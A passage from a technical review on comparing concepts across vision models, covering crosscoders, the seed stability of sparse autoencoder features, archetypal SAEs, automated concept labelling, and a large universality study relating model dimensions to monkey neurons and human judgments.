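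### Crosscoders with reserved concepts

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that computes one set of coefficients from several sets of activations together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, developed it for comparing layers of a language model and also tried it on pairs of models. For two models, it has the form

$$U=\sigma(A_1E_1+A_2E_2+b),\qquad A_1\approx UW_1,\qquad A_2\approx UW_2$$

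where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the encoders, *b* is a learned offset and *σ* sets most coefficients to zero. Unlike a USAE, a crosscoder has only one coefficient per concept for both models, so researchers can't check in which model a concept fires. They compare the lengths of the concept's vectors in the two dictionaries instead:

$$R=\frac{\lVert w_1\rVert}{\lVert w_1\rVert+\lVert w_2\rVert}$$

*R* is near 1 if the concept helps reconstruct only model 1, near 0 if it helps reconstruct only model 2, and near 0.5 if it helps reconstruct both. In the invented zebra example, the vector for stripes was (2, 0, 1) in model 1 and (0, 3) in model 2. Their lengths are 2.24 and 3, so *R* is 0.43 and the concept counts as shared. If the vector in model 2 were (0, 0.1), *R* would be 0.96.

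Most research on crosscoders concerns language models, and it shows that this measure can fail in both directions. Like USAEs, crosscoders favour shared concepts. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that an exclusive concept therefore has to cover more material to be included when dictionary space is limited. In their language models, exclusive concepts fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. In simulations, exclusive concepts also fired more often with 700 true concepts and 1,024 dictionary entries, but not with 450 and 4,096.

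When two models are very similar, their few differences may not appear. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that small, rare changes contribute so little to the reconstruction error that frequent shared concepts take nearly all the active places. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that crosscoders also overestimate what models share when the models' activations are very different. Conversely, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that one common sparsity penalty can make shared concepts look model-specific.

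Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address the bias towards shared concepts by dividing the dictionary into three pools before training. One pool is shared, and each model has a pool of its own. The concepts reserved for model 1 have no vector in model 2's dictionary. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert A_1-U_{S,1}W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert A_2-U_{S,2}W_2\rVert_F^2$$

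where *U* with the subscript *S*, 1 contains only the coefficients of the shared concepts and those reserved for model 1. A reserved concept no longer has to compete by being useful to both models.

In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that had ended up in a reserved pool, and others matched no real concept.

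Researchers choose the size of the pools, so the number of concepts in them does not estimate how many exclusive concepts a model has. On real language models, most reserved concepts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Across three runs with different random seeds, one broad concept appeared every time, while several narrower ones appeared only twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that "exclusive" refers to how a concept is represented. The other model may still encode the same information, but in a way that has no simple linear counterpart.

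### DINO and CLIP in one crosscoder

In August 2026, Jerpelea and Ananthram applied reserved pools to two vision models in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. Their dictionary consists of *blocks* of several directions each, an idea from the block-sparse featurizer that Thomas Fel and co-workers proposed earlier that year. A single direction can express only how strongly a property is present, while a block of three can also express a position, such as a hue on the colour circle. The method keeps the blocks whose coefficients are largest overall.

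A crosscoder that uses blocks can merge two unrelated concepts, one from each model, into a block that looks shared. For example, DINO's dictionary might use the first two coefficients of a block for the tilt of a scene, while CLIP's uses the third for printed text. An ordinary crosscoder has only one coefficient per concept, so it could merge tilt and text only if they always appeared together and with the same strength. In simulations with 64 shared and 64 exclusive concepts, Jerpelea and Ananthram often found merged blocks. Reserving blocks for each model, which they call *dedicated feature columns*, made these mergers much rarer.

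They then trained a crosscoder on activations from layer 10 of DINO and CLIP, with 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 reserved for each model. It explained 71% of the variance in DINO's activations and 66% in CLIP's. To find out what it had captured, they compared its blocks with those of dictionaries trained on each model alone, matching blocks that fired on the same inputs. The crosscoder recovered 82% of DINO's separately learned blocks but only 53% of CLIP's. Combining these figures with the published shares for each pool gives the following breakdown:

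| Where the match was | DINO's blocks | CLIP's blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | 21% | 33% |
| Pool reserved for DINO | 60% | 3% |
| Pool reserved for CLIP | 1% | 17% |
| No match | 18% | 47% |

Jerpelea and Ananthram leave open two explanations for the gap. CLIP's visual concepts may be largely a subset of DINO's, in which case CLIP would need few blocks of its own, or CLIP's concepts may be harder to recover.

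The figures do not fit well with CLIP's concepts being a strict subset of DINO's. If DINO represented everything that CLIP does, the shared pool should contain nearly all of CLIP's blocks, but it contains only a third of them. Another 17% matched the pool reserved for CLIP, and the 47% without a match could be either shared or exclusive. The second explanation accounts for the missing matches more easily, and the slightly lower explained variance for CLIP is consistent with it. CLIP's dictionary may also change more from one training run to the next. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested stability across ten random seeds, but only on simulated data. If two dictionaries trained separately on CLIP also shared only about half their blocks, the 53% match rate would not be evidence about DINO.

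The 60% in the pool reserved for DINO is equally hard to interpret. In a separate comparison, the researchers matched blocks from dictionaries trained on DINO and CLIP individually and concluded that truly private blocks are rare. The findings are compatible if many reserved blocks represent things that CLIP also represents. Training fills a reserved pool with whatever reduces DINO's reconstruction error, including variants of shared concepts. The 3% of CLIP's blocks that matched DINO's pool are direct evidence of this overlap, because the matching reserved blocks fire on much the same inputs as blocks learned from CLIP alone.

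The matching rule may also inflate the figure. The paper gives no minimum correlation for a match. Its preferred dictionaries for single models have 16,384 dimensions in blocks of three, or about 5,460 blocks. If the comparison used dictionaries of that size, about 3,270 of DINO's blocks matched a pool of only 2,048, so many of them must have shared partners. One-to-one matching would remove this duplication, and predicting each reserved block's coefficients from CLIP's activations would show how many of the reserved blocks are specific to DINO.

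## How stable and how readable the extracted concepts are

Jerpelea and Ananthram's crosscoder results for CLIP are hard to interpret without a second dictionary trained on CLIP alone. Every concept-based comparison has the same problem. If running the extraction twice on one model gives different concepts, a difference between two models' concepts may come from the extraction rather than the models. The names people give the concepts must also be accurate, or a comparison based on concepts such as "bird tails" and "printed text" will be misleading.

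### Two runs on the same model

The best-known measurements come from language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Each concept in an SAE has an encoder vector, which determines when the concept is active, and a dictionary vector, which the concept adds to the reconstruction. They paired the concepts of two SAEs one to one, once by their encoder vectors and once by their dictionary vectors. They counted a concept as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

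By this rule, two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 concepts in the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% of their roughly 131,000 concepts in Llama 3 8B. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the concepts in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active concepts reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. TopK SAEs were less stable than the older ReLU type, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients instead of keeping the *K* largest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of what the model represents.

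*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* is the closest equivalent for vision. It trained five ReLU SAEs with different seeds for each of four combinations of model, layer and dictionary size. It then paired 128 sampled concepts from each SAE with their matches in the other four, which gives 2,560 pairs per combination.

The study also compared the effects of matched concepts. It removed a concept from the activations at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change *δ* in the model's final output. It did the same for the matched concept, which gives a second change *δ*′. The pair passes if

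$$\frac{\sum\lVert \delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert \delta\rVert^2}\le 0.25$$

where the sums run over a set of test images. A match that causes the same change at half the strength only just passes.

| Model and layer | Dictionary size | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs with the same effect | Concepts with the same effect in all five SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
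| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 51% | 41% | Not computed |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% | 58% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% | 33% |

Vision SAEs therefore have the same problem, and halving the dictionary made them much more stable, as in language models. Larger studies may find higher absolute figures, because these SAEs were trained on only 4,000 photographs. The SAEs for DINOv2's layer 6 were also not very sparse, averaging 552 active concepts per patch.

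Similar directions do not guarantee similar effects. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed the test. Two concepts can point the same way but be active on different parts of an image. A cheaper check, which does not require running the later layers, compares what the two concepts add to the activations. The relative squared difference is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where *c* is the cosine between the two dictionary vectors, *ρ* the cosine between the two lists of coefficients and *r* the ratio of the lists' lengths. With *r* = 1 and both cosines at 0.9, the difference is 0.38, which is already above the limit of 0.25. This check wrongly predicted the effect for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each of the three main settings. The author added it after seeing the first results, but it did about as well on new images.

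### New concepts or new axes?

A concept that disappears when the seed changes may be an accident of training, or both SAEs may have found the same subspace but divided it along different axes. Suppose one dictionary contains the concepts (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also at right angles to each other. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but each concept's best match has a cosine of only 0.67, so no pair would pass a threshold of 0.7.

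Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this in language models. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each concept reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most concepts appeared in either nearly every run or almost none. This average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because only the dictionary vectors had to match, and the models and dictionary sizes also differed. As a group, the unstable concepts covered much the same region in every run. Removing four times as many unstable concepts as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

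For vision, the evidence is less encouraging. *Carrying Feature Ablations* also tried to replace a concept with a weighted sum of all the concepts in the other SAE. This should often work if the second dictionary divides the same information differently. But in each setting, 544 to 2,048 pairs lacked a close match, and the weighted sum worked for at most 11 of them. Two SAEs may still cover the same region, as in GPT-2, while assigning coefficients so differently that no fixed weighted sum can translate one into the other. A regression like the one in RSVC avoids part of the problem because it predicts a concept from the second model's activations instead of from the second dictionary.

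### Tying concepts to real activations

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make dictionaries for vision models more stable. An ordinary SAE can place a concept vector anywhere in activation space, including in directions that no image ever produces. The archetypal SAE allows only mixtures of real activations:

1. Group all the activations with k-means clustering and keep the cluster centres, 32,000 of them in the experiments.
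2. Define each concept vector as a weighted average of these centres, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.
3. Train the weights together with the encoder, and leave the centres fixed.
4. In the *relaxed* version, also allow each concept vector to move a short distance away from its weighted average.

With *C* for the matrix of centres and *P* for the weights, the dictionary is

$$W=PC+\Lambda,\qquad P_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=1,\quad \lVert\Lambda_i\rVert\le\delta$$

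where *Λ* is the deviation and *δ* its maximum length. In the invented zebra example, suppose the two centres are the zebra flank (6, 0, 3) and the meadow (0, 2, 2). The strict version can then use either of them or a mixture such as (3, 1, 2.5), but not (1, −1, 0), which has a negative entry. Both original concepts remain available, because (6, 0, 3) points in the same direction as "stripes" and (0, 2, 2) in the same direction as "grass".

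Fel and colleagues measured stability as the average cosine between matched concept vectors across four runs. On DINOv2, with 2,000 concepts, they found:

| Method | Stability | *R*² of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 0.895 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.710 | 0.839 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 0.674 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 0.555 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 0.893 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE is about as stable as the two variants of NMF and reconstructs activations almost as well as a TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues suggest that a stability of about 0.5 means that half the concepts reappear when the seed changes. But an average of 0.5 could also mean that every concept has a mediocre match between seeds.

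The method requires clustering the whole dataset first. About 2% of its concepts were never active, and some were near-duplicates. The most similar pair of concept vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the TopK SAE.

Two further tests did not depend on comparing runs. One used collages of four objects to check whether each kind of object had its own concept. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from 81% with a TopK SAE to 94% with the relaxed archetypal version. The 81% is only slightly better than always answering "absent", which would score 80% because each collage shows four of 20 objects. In the other test, the archetypal concepts aligned better with the directions that a model's classifier uses for its labels.

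#### Does the constraint cause the stability?

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) disputes the explanation for the gain in stability. All the archetypal runs started from the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training, whereas the ordinary SAEs started from different random vectors. The high agreement between archetypal runs after training may show only that training did not move the concepts far.

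Brzozowski and Chung also used random starting points for archetypal SAEs trained on a language model, Pythia 160M. After 50 million tokens, the average distance (1 minus the cosine) between the dictionaries of two runs was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The archetypal constraint seemed to slow convergence.

They also object to the measure itself. If all activations share a large common component, the cluster centres point in roughly the same direction, so any two have a high cosine whatever they represent. For DINOv2, the average cosine between different centres was 0.30, and subtracting the mean activation reduced it to zero. Fel and colleagues report that they standardized the activations, which would remove this component, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

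The published figures fit this objection. *Archetypal SAE* reports a "stable rank" for each dictionary, from which we can calculate the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along a single direction. This share is 0.7% for the TopK SAE and between 15% and 19% for the archetypal SAE and the two NMF variants, which all have stabilities above 0.92. A common component could produce this pattern, although it may not be the only cause.

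A fixed start is useful for anyone who needs the same dictionary every time, but it does not show that the data determine the concepts. A concept missing from a second model's dictionary may therefore still be present in the model. A better test would compute the cluster centres from different images in each run. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) takes another approach, based on sparse coding. On CLIP, this approach reproduced the sizes and centres of groups of similar concepts more consistently across seeds than the methods it was compared with, especially for small groups.

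### How many USAE concepts appear in ordinary dictionaries?

A USAE adds another source of variation because it trains the dictionaries of several models together. To see how this changes the concepts, Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on each model. They matched the entries in each SAE's dictionary one to one with those in the USAE's dictionary for the same model and counted the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5.

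| Model | USAE concepts with a match above 0.5 | Average cosine for the 1,000 concepts that co-fire most |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 23% | 0.40 |
| DINOv2 | 26% | 0.65 |
| ViT | 38% | 0.52 |

Random vectors with the same mean and variance produced no matches above 0.5, so the overlap is not due to chance. But the threshold is low, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Most USAE concepts still did not reach it, including about 4,500 of the 6,144 for DINOv2.

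Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training discovers shared concepts that training on one model misses. This is plausible, because nothing in an ordinary SAE's training favours concepts that other models also represent. The unmatched concepts could equally be substitutes created by joint training, like the "corner" concept that fires on buildings in the ViT. Under either explanation, seed variation would also lower the overlap. In Fel and colleagues' test, two TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 had an average cosine of only 0.54, so a second ordinary SAE would probably also have failed to match many of the first's concepts.

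To separate these explanations, researchers could train, say, five ordinary SAEs on each model and five USAEs, using the same images, dictionary size and number of active concepts. The overlap among the ordinary SAEs would show how much disagreement to expect from the seed alone. If that overlap were also about 26% for DINOv2, the USAE's low figure would need no further explanation. If it were much higher, researchers could examine the USAE concepts that recur across seeds. Of these, the ones that also appear in at least one ordinary dictionary for every model are real shared concepts that a single run can miss. The ones that appear only in USAEs could still be substitutes, so researchers would have to test them on images that separate the proposed meaning from its usual context.

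### Can anyone predict when a concept is active?

Even a perfectly stable concept is of little use for explaining a difference if nobody can tell what it stands for. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this by checking whether a written description of a concept predicts its coefficients on new images. An AI model did most of the work:

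1. Find the ten images with the highest average coefficients for the concept.
2. Divide each image into 16 squares and have LLaVA, a model that accepts images, describe every square.
3. Give a language model the descriptions and coefficients for five of the images, and ask what the concept has in common across them.
4. Give the language model its own answer and the descriptions of ten new images, five from the top ten and five random ones. Ask it to predict the coefficient of every square on a scale from 0 to 10.
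5. Correlate the predictions with the actual coefficients.

The researchers applied this test to up to 200 concepts in each of 27 SAEs, covering three types of SAE, three vision models (DINO, a ViT and SigLIP) and three image collections. One of the SAE types uses *matching pursuit*, which picks the best-fitting concept, subtracts it from the activation and repeats this on what is left.

| Type of SAE | Active concepts per patch, of 12,288 | *R*² of the reconstruction | Mean correlation over nine SAEs |
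|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | About 6,100 | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.26 |
| TopK | About 2,400 | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | About 100 | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.35 |

All 27 SAEs reconstructed activations well, but the descriptions predicted the coefficients poorly. In one SAE, the correlation was 0.35, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the coefficients. Randomly shuffling the descriptions of the squares reduced that correlation to about zero, so the descriptions do have some predictive value.

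The low score for TopK is weak evidence about other TopK dictionaries. An activation in these models has 384 or 768 numbers, so an SAE with 2,400 active concepts can reconstruct it without separating visual properties. The procedure can also lower scores, because LLaVA's descriptions leave out visual detail and a fixed grid can cut an object into pieces that are hard to recognize.

The human part of the study was small, with usable answers from sixteen participants for two concepts from one matching-pursuit SAE. Participants looked at five images with the coefficients marked, described the concept and then predicted whether the coefficients on ten new images were low, medium or high. Their predictions had a mean correlation with the actual values of 0.51 for "branches" and 0.63 for "water", compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Over 14 images, the correlation between the human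 and model scores was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

This supports the automatic score only weakly. Both concepts were easy to recognize, so the experiment does not show whether people would also fail on concepts where the language model scored near zero. The researchers excluded participants who gave vague descriptions or none, which probably raised the human scores.

Chiaburu and colleagues found that their score did not correlate strongly with other common measures of SAE quality, including reconstruction accuracy, sparsity and the similarity of the images that activate a concept. Good reconstruction is therefore not strong evidence that people can read a dictionary's concepts.

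These results suggest treating a concept name based on top images as a hypothesis. The language model in this test also derived its descriptions from top images, and most of them did not predict the coefficients well. Even the two successful human examples left much of the variation unexplained. It would be more reliable to write down the name and then use it to predict the coefficients on new images, including some with medium values. Kondapaneni and colleagues' example of hands lifting a barbell did not include such a test.

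A concept can also be readable without being stable. Paulo and Belrose found a concept for definite articles and similar words in legal texts, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 on a comparable test. The closest concept in an SAE trained with another seed mainly represented punctuation, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.27.

### Are single neurons a better unit?

Neurons don't have to be extracted, so their meaning can't depend on an SAE's random seed. Two recent publications argue they are also easier to understand than most researchers assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November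 2026), Anthropic reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

The words "at once" matter for comparing models because a neuron could stand for dog faces in some images and car wheels in others without ever mixing the two in one image. Someone explaining a single prediction could easily interpret that neuron. But its correlation with another model's dog-face neuron over all images would still be low, as Longon and colleagues' calculation for mixed neurons shows.

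For vision, the evidence is mixed. Bau and colleagues found that rotating a layer's coordinates destroyed most of its recognizable units, so individual neurons have a special status in convolutional networks. But Longon and colleagues found that matching SAE concepts instead of neurons raised the agreement between deep layers of ImageNet networks.

Chiaburu and colleagues directly compared DINO's neurons with the concepts of a ReLU SAE on bird photographs, treating each number in DINO's activations as a neuron. At the final layer, values predicted from descriptions of the neurons had a mean correlation of 0.28 with the actual values, compared with 0.35 for the SAE concepts. But the neurons did slightly better on the similarity of the images that activate a unit (0.060 compared with 0.050). The comparisons in earlier layers are not informative, because they had to exclude between 127 and 181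 neurons whose actual and predicted values were both zero throughout.

This test may also underrate neurons. It treats negative values as zero, whereas Cammarata counts positive and negative activations as separate functions. In work on transformers, "neuron" usually means a unit inside the small network in each layer, not a number in the layer's output. Repeating Cammarata's analysis on DINOv2 or SigLIP would be more informative.

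Perfectly readable neurons would not solve the matching problem, because they would remove the variation between runs of the extraction but not between training runs of the model. Li and colleagues' networks differed only in their initial weights, yet most neurons in the later layers had no close counterpart in the other networks.

### What a comparison should report

Any comparison of models would benefit most from a second extraction from each model, with a new seed and a new starting dictionary. Suppose two dictionaries for DINOv2 agree on 50% of their concepts, while a DINOv2 dictionary and a SigLIP dictionary agree on 45%. Then only the gap of five percentage points could reflect a difference between the models. Without the 50% figure, a reader might attribute the full 55% disagreement to that difference.

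Fel and colleagues saw similar instability when they changed 5% or 10% of the training data instead of the seed. Researchers should therefore report which images they used to learn the concepts and which they used to compare them, and keep the two sets separate. They should also report the layer, the dictionary size and the number of concepts active at once. In DINOv2, changing the layer or halving the dictionary shifted the share of matched concepts that had the same effect by about 30 percentage points, more than many reported differences between models.

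Reconstruction error is worth reporting because a model that the dictionary reconstructs poorly will seem to lack concepts it has. But a low error does not mean that the concepts would stay the same with more training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE that had a training budget of 500 million activations. With a budget of 5 million, reconstruction was close to the reference but only 2% of the concepts matched, and with 50 million, 29% matched.

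Finally, each score needs a chance baseline computed by the same procedure. *Carrying Feature Ablations* used several baselines. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had fixed random concept vectors, and none of 4,608 passed when the matches between trained SAEs were shuffled. The 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2 is therefore low but well above chance. Many of the comparisons between vision models lack such a baseline, including those that use the binary success rate. Concept names also need a baseline, because earlier work cited by Gerasimov and colleagues found that automatic methods produced plausible descriptions even for SAEs trained on untrained language models with random weights.

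## What comparisons across architectures, training methods and scale have found

In May 2026, Mahner and colleagues published the largest concept-level comparison of vision models. They extracted concepts from each model repeatedly and compared every score with a chance baseline, two safeguards that many smaller comparisons lack. The 162 models were 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, 9 MLP-Mixers (which combine image patches without convolution or attention) and 3 hybrids. They had learned tasks as different as naming objects, matching photographs to captions and estimating depth. This variety let the researchers ask which concepts recur, and whether architecture, training or size affects how much a model shares with the others.

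### From similarities to universality scores

The images came from THINGS, a collection of object photographs. Mahner and colleagues used 12 photographs of each of 1,854 kinds of object, or 22,248 in total, and proceeded as follows:

1. Record each model's activation for every image in the penultimate layer.
2. Convert the distance between every pair of activations into a similarity between 0 and 1.
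3. Decompose each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every image a non-negative weight.
4. Pair these dimensions one to one with the 50 dimensions of every other model, and score each pair.
5. Correct the scores for chance and average them over the other 161 models.

With *a* for an activation, the similarity of images *i* and *j* in step 2 is

$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a_i-a_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

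The researchers chose *σ* for each model to balance stable dimensions against accurate reconstruction. The best value was usually 0.4 to 0.5 times the median distance between images. At that setting, two images at the median distance have a similarity of 0.04 to 0.14, and two images at a quarter of that distance have a similarity of 0.82 to 0.88, so the table mainly records which images are close neighbours.

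Step 3 uses symmetric NMF, which looks for a single matrix *W* such that

$$S\approx WW^{\top}$$

Two images count as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. For example, if one photograph has weights of 0.8 for "animal" and 0.3 for "green", and another has 0.7 and 0, their reconstructed similarity is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56.

The score for a pair of dimensions is the squared cosine between their lists of weights. Even unrelated dimensions overlap a little because no weight is negative. The researchers therefore shuffled the images of one model 1,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold *t*. The corrected score is

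$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\cos^2-t}{1-t}\right)$$

and its average over the other models is the dimension's universality score. A cosine of 0.8 with a threshold of 0.1, for example, gives (0.64 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.6. A dimension with such a match in half the models and none in the rest scores 0.3, as does one with a weak match of 0.3 everywhere. The average does not distinguish between these cases.

Among all 8,100 dimensions, the highest universality score was 0.54 and the mean was about 0.20. Repeating the decomposition on the same model gave a median agreement of 0.84, so even the most universal dimension reached only 64% of this practical ceiling. The ceiling is generous because the researchers repeated only the decomposition and did not retrain the models. Universality is therefore a matter of degree. In 80% of models, at least one dimension scored in the top quarter of all dimensions and at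 least one in the bottom quarter.

The scores do not depend much on the details of the procedure. Ranking the models by their average score across dimensions gave a similar order on ObjectNet, a collection of objects in cluttered scenes (rank correlation 0.81), and when the researchers kept only a random fifth of the models (0.97). One-to-one matching could penalize a concept that another model splits in two, but this does not explain the overall pattern, because a regression that can combine several of the other model's dimensions gave similar scores (0.82).

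### What the shared dimensions represent

To find out what the dimensions represent, Mahner and colleagues grouped similar ones and chose one from each of the 1,059 groups. For each chosen dimension, participants saw the 64 images with the highest weights and decided whether the images shared a meaning, a visual appearance, both or neither. Most raters found 78% of the dimensions uninterpretable at low universality, compared with 4% at high universality. At high universality, 80% of the dimensions had a shared meaning, with or without a shared appearance. Purely visual dimensions were about equally common at all levels of universality.

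Individual labels were less certain than these percentages suggest. When the researchers randomly split each dimension's raters in half, the two halves chose the same majority label only 57% of the time. The display also showed at most one photograph per kind of object, which could make a narrow but meaningful concept look uninterpretable. For example, a dimension specific to umbrellas would appear as one umbrella among 63 other objects.

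Two checks that did not use raters support the main pattern. If a dimension represents a kind of object, its weights should be similar for all 12 photographs of that object. In the most universal tenth of the dimensions, differences between kinds of object accounted for about 78% of the variation in weights, compared with about 29% in the least universal tenth. The researchers also tried to predict each dimension's weights from a language model's representations of the object names. Dimensions that were predicted more accurately this way tended to be more universal (rank correlation 0.62). The accuracy of predictions from colour, contrast, edges and similar image statistics had no such relationship with universality.

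These findings come from the penultimate layer, where models prepare their output. The researchers repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, with new raters:

| Depth | Mean universality | Correlation of universality with shared meaning | Correlation of universality with interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.377 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Middle | 0.349 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Late | 0.243 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
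| Penultimate | 0.196 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Universal dimensions were easier to interpret at every depth, but the models agreed most in the early layers, where raters labelled only 3% of dimensions as purely semantic. Mahner and colleagues caution that each depth has its own reference set, but Vielhaben and colleagues and Kondapaneni and colleagues also found the greatest similarity in early layers. The similarity between models therefore reflects shared meaning only near the output.

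Agreement can also arise without training. Randomly weighted networks from 79 architectures had a mean universality of 0.223 when compared with each other, slightly above the figure for trained models. Processing the same images with similar operations is apparently enough to create common structure. The same random networks scored only 0.047 against the trained models, barely above the 0.030 for pure noise, so their common structure differs from what training produces. A high universality score is therefore informative only if the reference models are trained.

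### Architecture, training and size

Mahner and colleagues next averaged each model's 50 scores and compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect. Accuracy on ImageNet had no clear relationship with universality (rank correlation −0.04 over 101 models), and neither did the number of parameters (correlation 0.08 over all 162). The controlled comparisons gave these results:

| What varied | Models | Estimated effect on universality | Significant after correction for multiple tests |
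|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, with training on ImageNet labels | 64 | 7% of the variance (95% interval −2% to 29%) | No |
| ImageNet-1K or the larger ImageNet-21K | 12 | 0.18 standard deviations | No |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised training | 10 | 1.76 standard deviations | No |
| Training on images, image-text pairs or both | 9 | 38% of the variance | No |
| Visual task in the Taskonomy collection | 23 | 60% of the variance | Yes |

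Contrastive training teaches a model to match different views of the same image and distinguish them from other images. The Taskonomy models are ResNet-50s that learned different tasks from the same images. Those trained to classify objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on three-dimensional, geometric and two-dimensional tasks, with denoising last.

The researchers conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. This fairly summarizes the significance tests, but it does not mean that design is irrelevant. The estimated effect of the training objective is large in all three comparisons that vary it, and with only nine or ten models, a large real effect can easily miss the threshold for significance. The estimated effect of architecture is small, but its interval extends to 29% of the variance.

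The content of the training images may also matter more than their number. In a separate test of four networks with the same architecture and objective, the one trained only on faces had a universality of 0.056, compared with 0.086 for scenes, 0.102 for the varied photographs of Open Images and 0.106 for ImageNet-1K. The face network scored lowest even though its training set was more than twice the size of ImageNet-1K. Four networks are too few to establish a general rule, especially since the training sets differ in both size and content.

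Seven CLIP models with the same architecture and objective but different web-scale datasets had unusually similar universality scores. Mahner and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of dataset matters little. It equally suggests that architecture, objective or both influence universality, since the models shared both.

The choice of reference models complicates all these comparisons. At least 64 of the 162 models learned to predict ImageNet-1K labels, so a model can score well partly by resembling this large group. Leaving out models of the same architectural family preserved most of the pattern (correlation 0.83) but did not balance the training tasks. Giving each type of training equal weight in the average would show whether classifiers still seem more universal than, say, models trained to estimate depth.

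### Monkey neurons and human judgments

If different models arrive at the same dimensions because those dimensions reflect the visual world, animals might represent them too. Mahner and colleagues tested this with recordings from two macaques that had seen the same 22,248 photographs. The recordings came from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a brain region involved in recognizing objects. The researchers used each model's 50 dimensions to predict activity at 298 recording sites. Models with higher average universality tended to give better predictions (correlation 0.74).

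In about 4.6 million human judgments, people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. Universality correlated at 0.76 with how often a model's dimensions predicted the choice. Within each model, the 25 most universal dimensions predicted the choice 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other 25 and 33% by chance. This difference was highly consistent across models but small.

Object categories do not fully explain these relationships. After the researchers adjusted for how strongly each model's dimensions followed object categories, the correlation was 0.76 for the monkeys and 0.58 for the human judgments. But the untrained networks show that other causes can contribute. Among these networks, universality still correlated at 0.67 with success on the human judgments, although their average success rate was only 35%. Universality had no clear relationship with how well they predicted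 IT activity (0.06).

The 162 models are not independent either. The Taskonomy networks, for example, share an architecture and training images, and all have low universality. If such groups also predict brain activity poorly, they could create much of the correlation, even if universality made no difference among otherwise similar models. Calculating the correlation within the 64 ImageNet classifiers would address this. Training models towards human judgments usually raised their universality, which is more direct evidence of a link than any of these correlations.

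### Are shared concepts more important?

Thasarathan and colleagues report that the most important concepts in their USAE are highly universal. A concept's importance correlated at 0.63 with the number of patches on which it fired in DINOv2, SigLIP and the ViT at once. Among concepts that fired together in all three on more than 1,000 patches, the correlation was 0.89. Mahner and colleagues found almost no relationship between universality and importance, with a correlation of 0.01 over all dimensions and typically 0.08 within a model.

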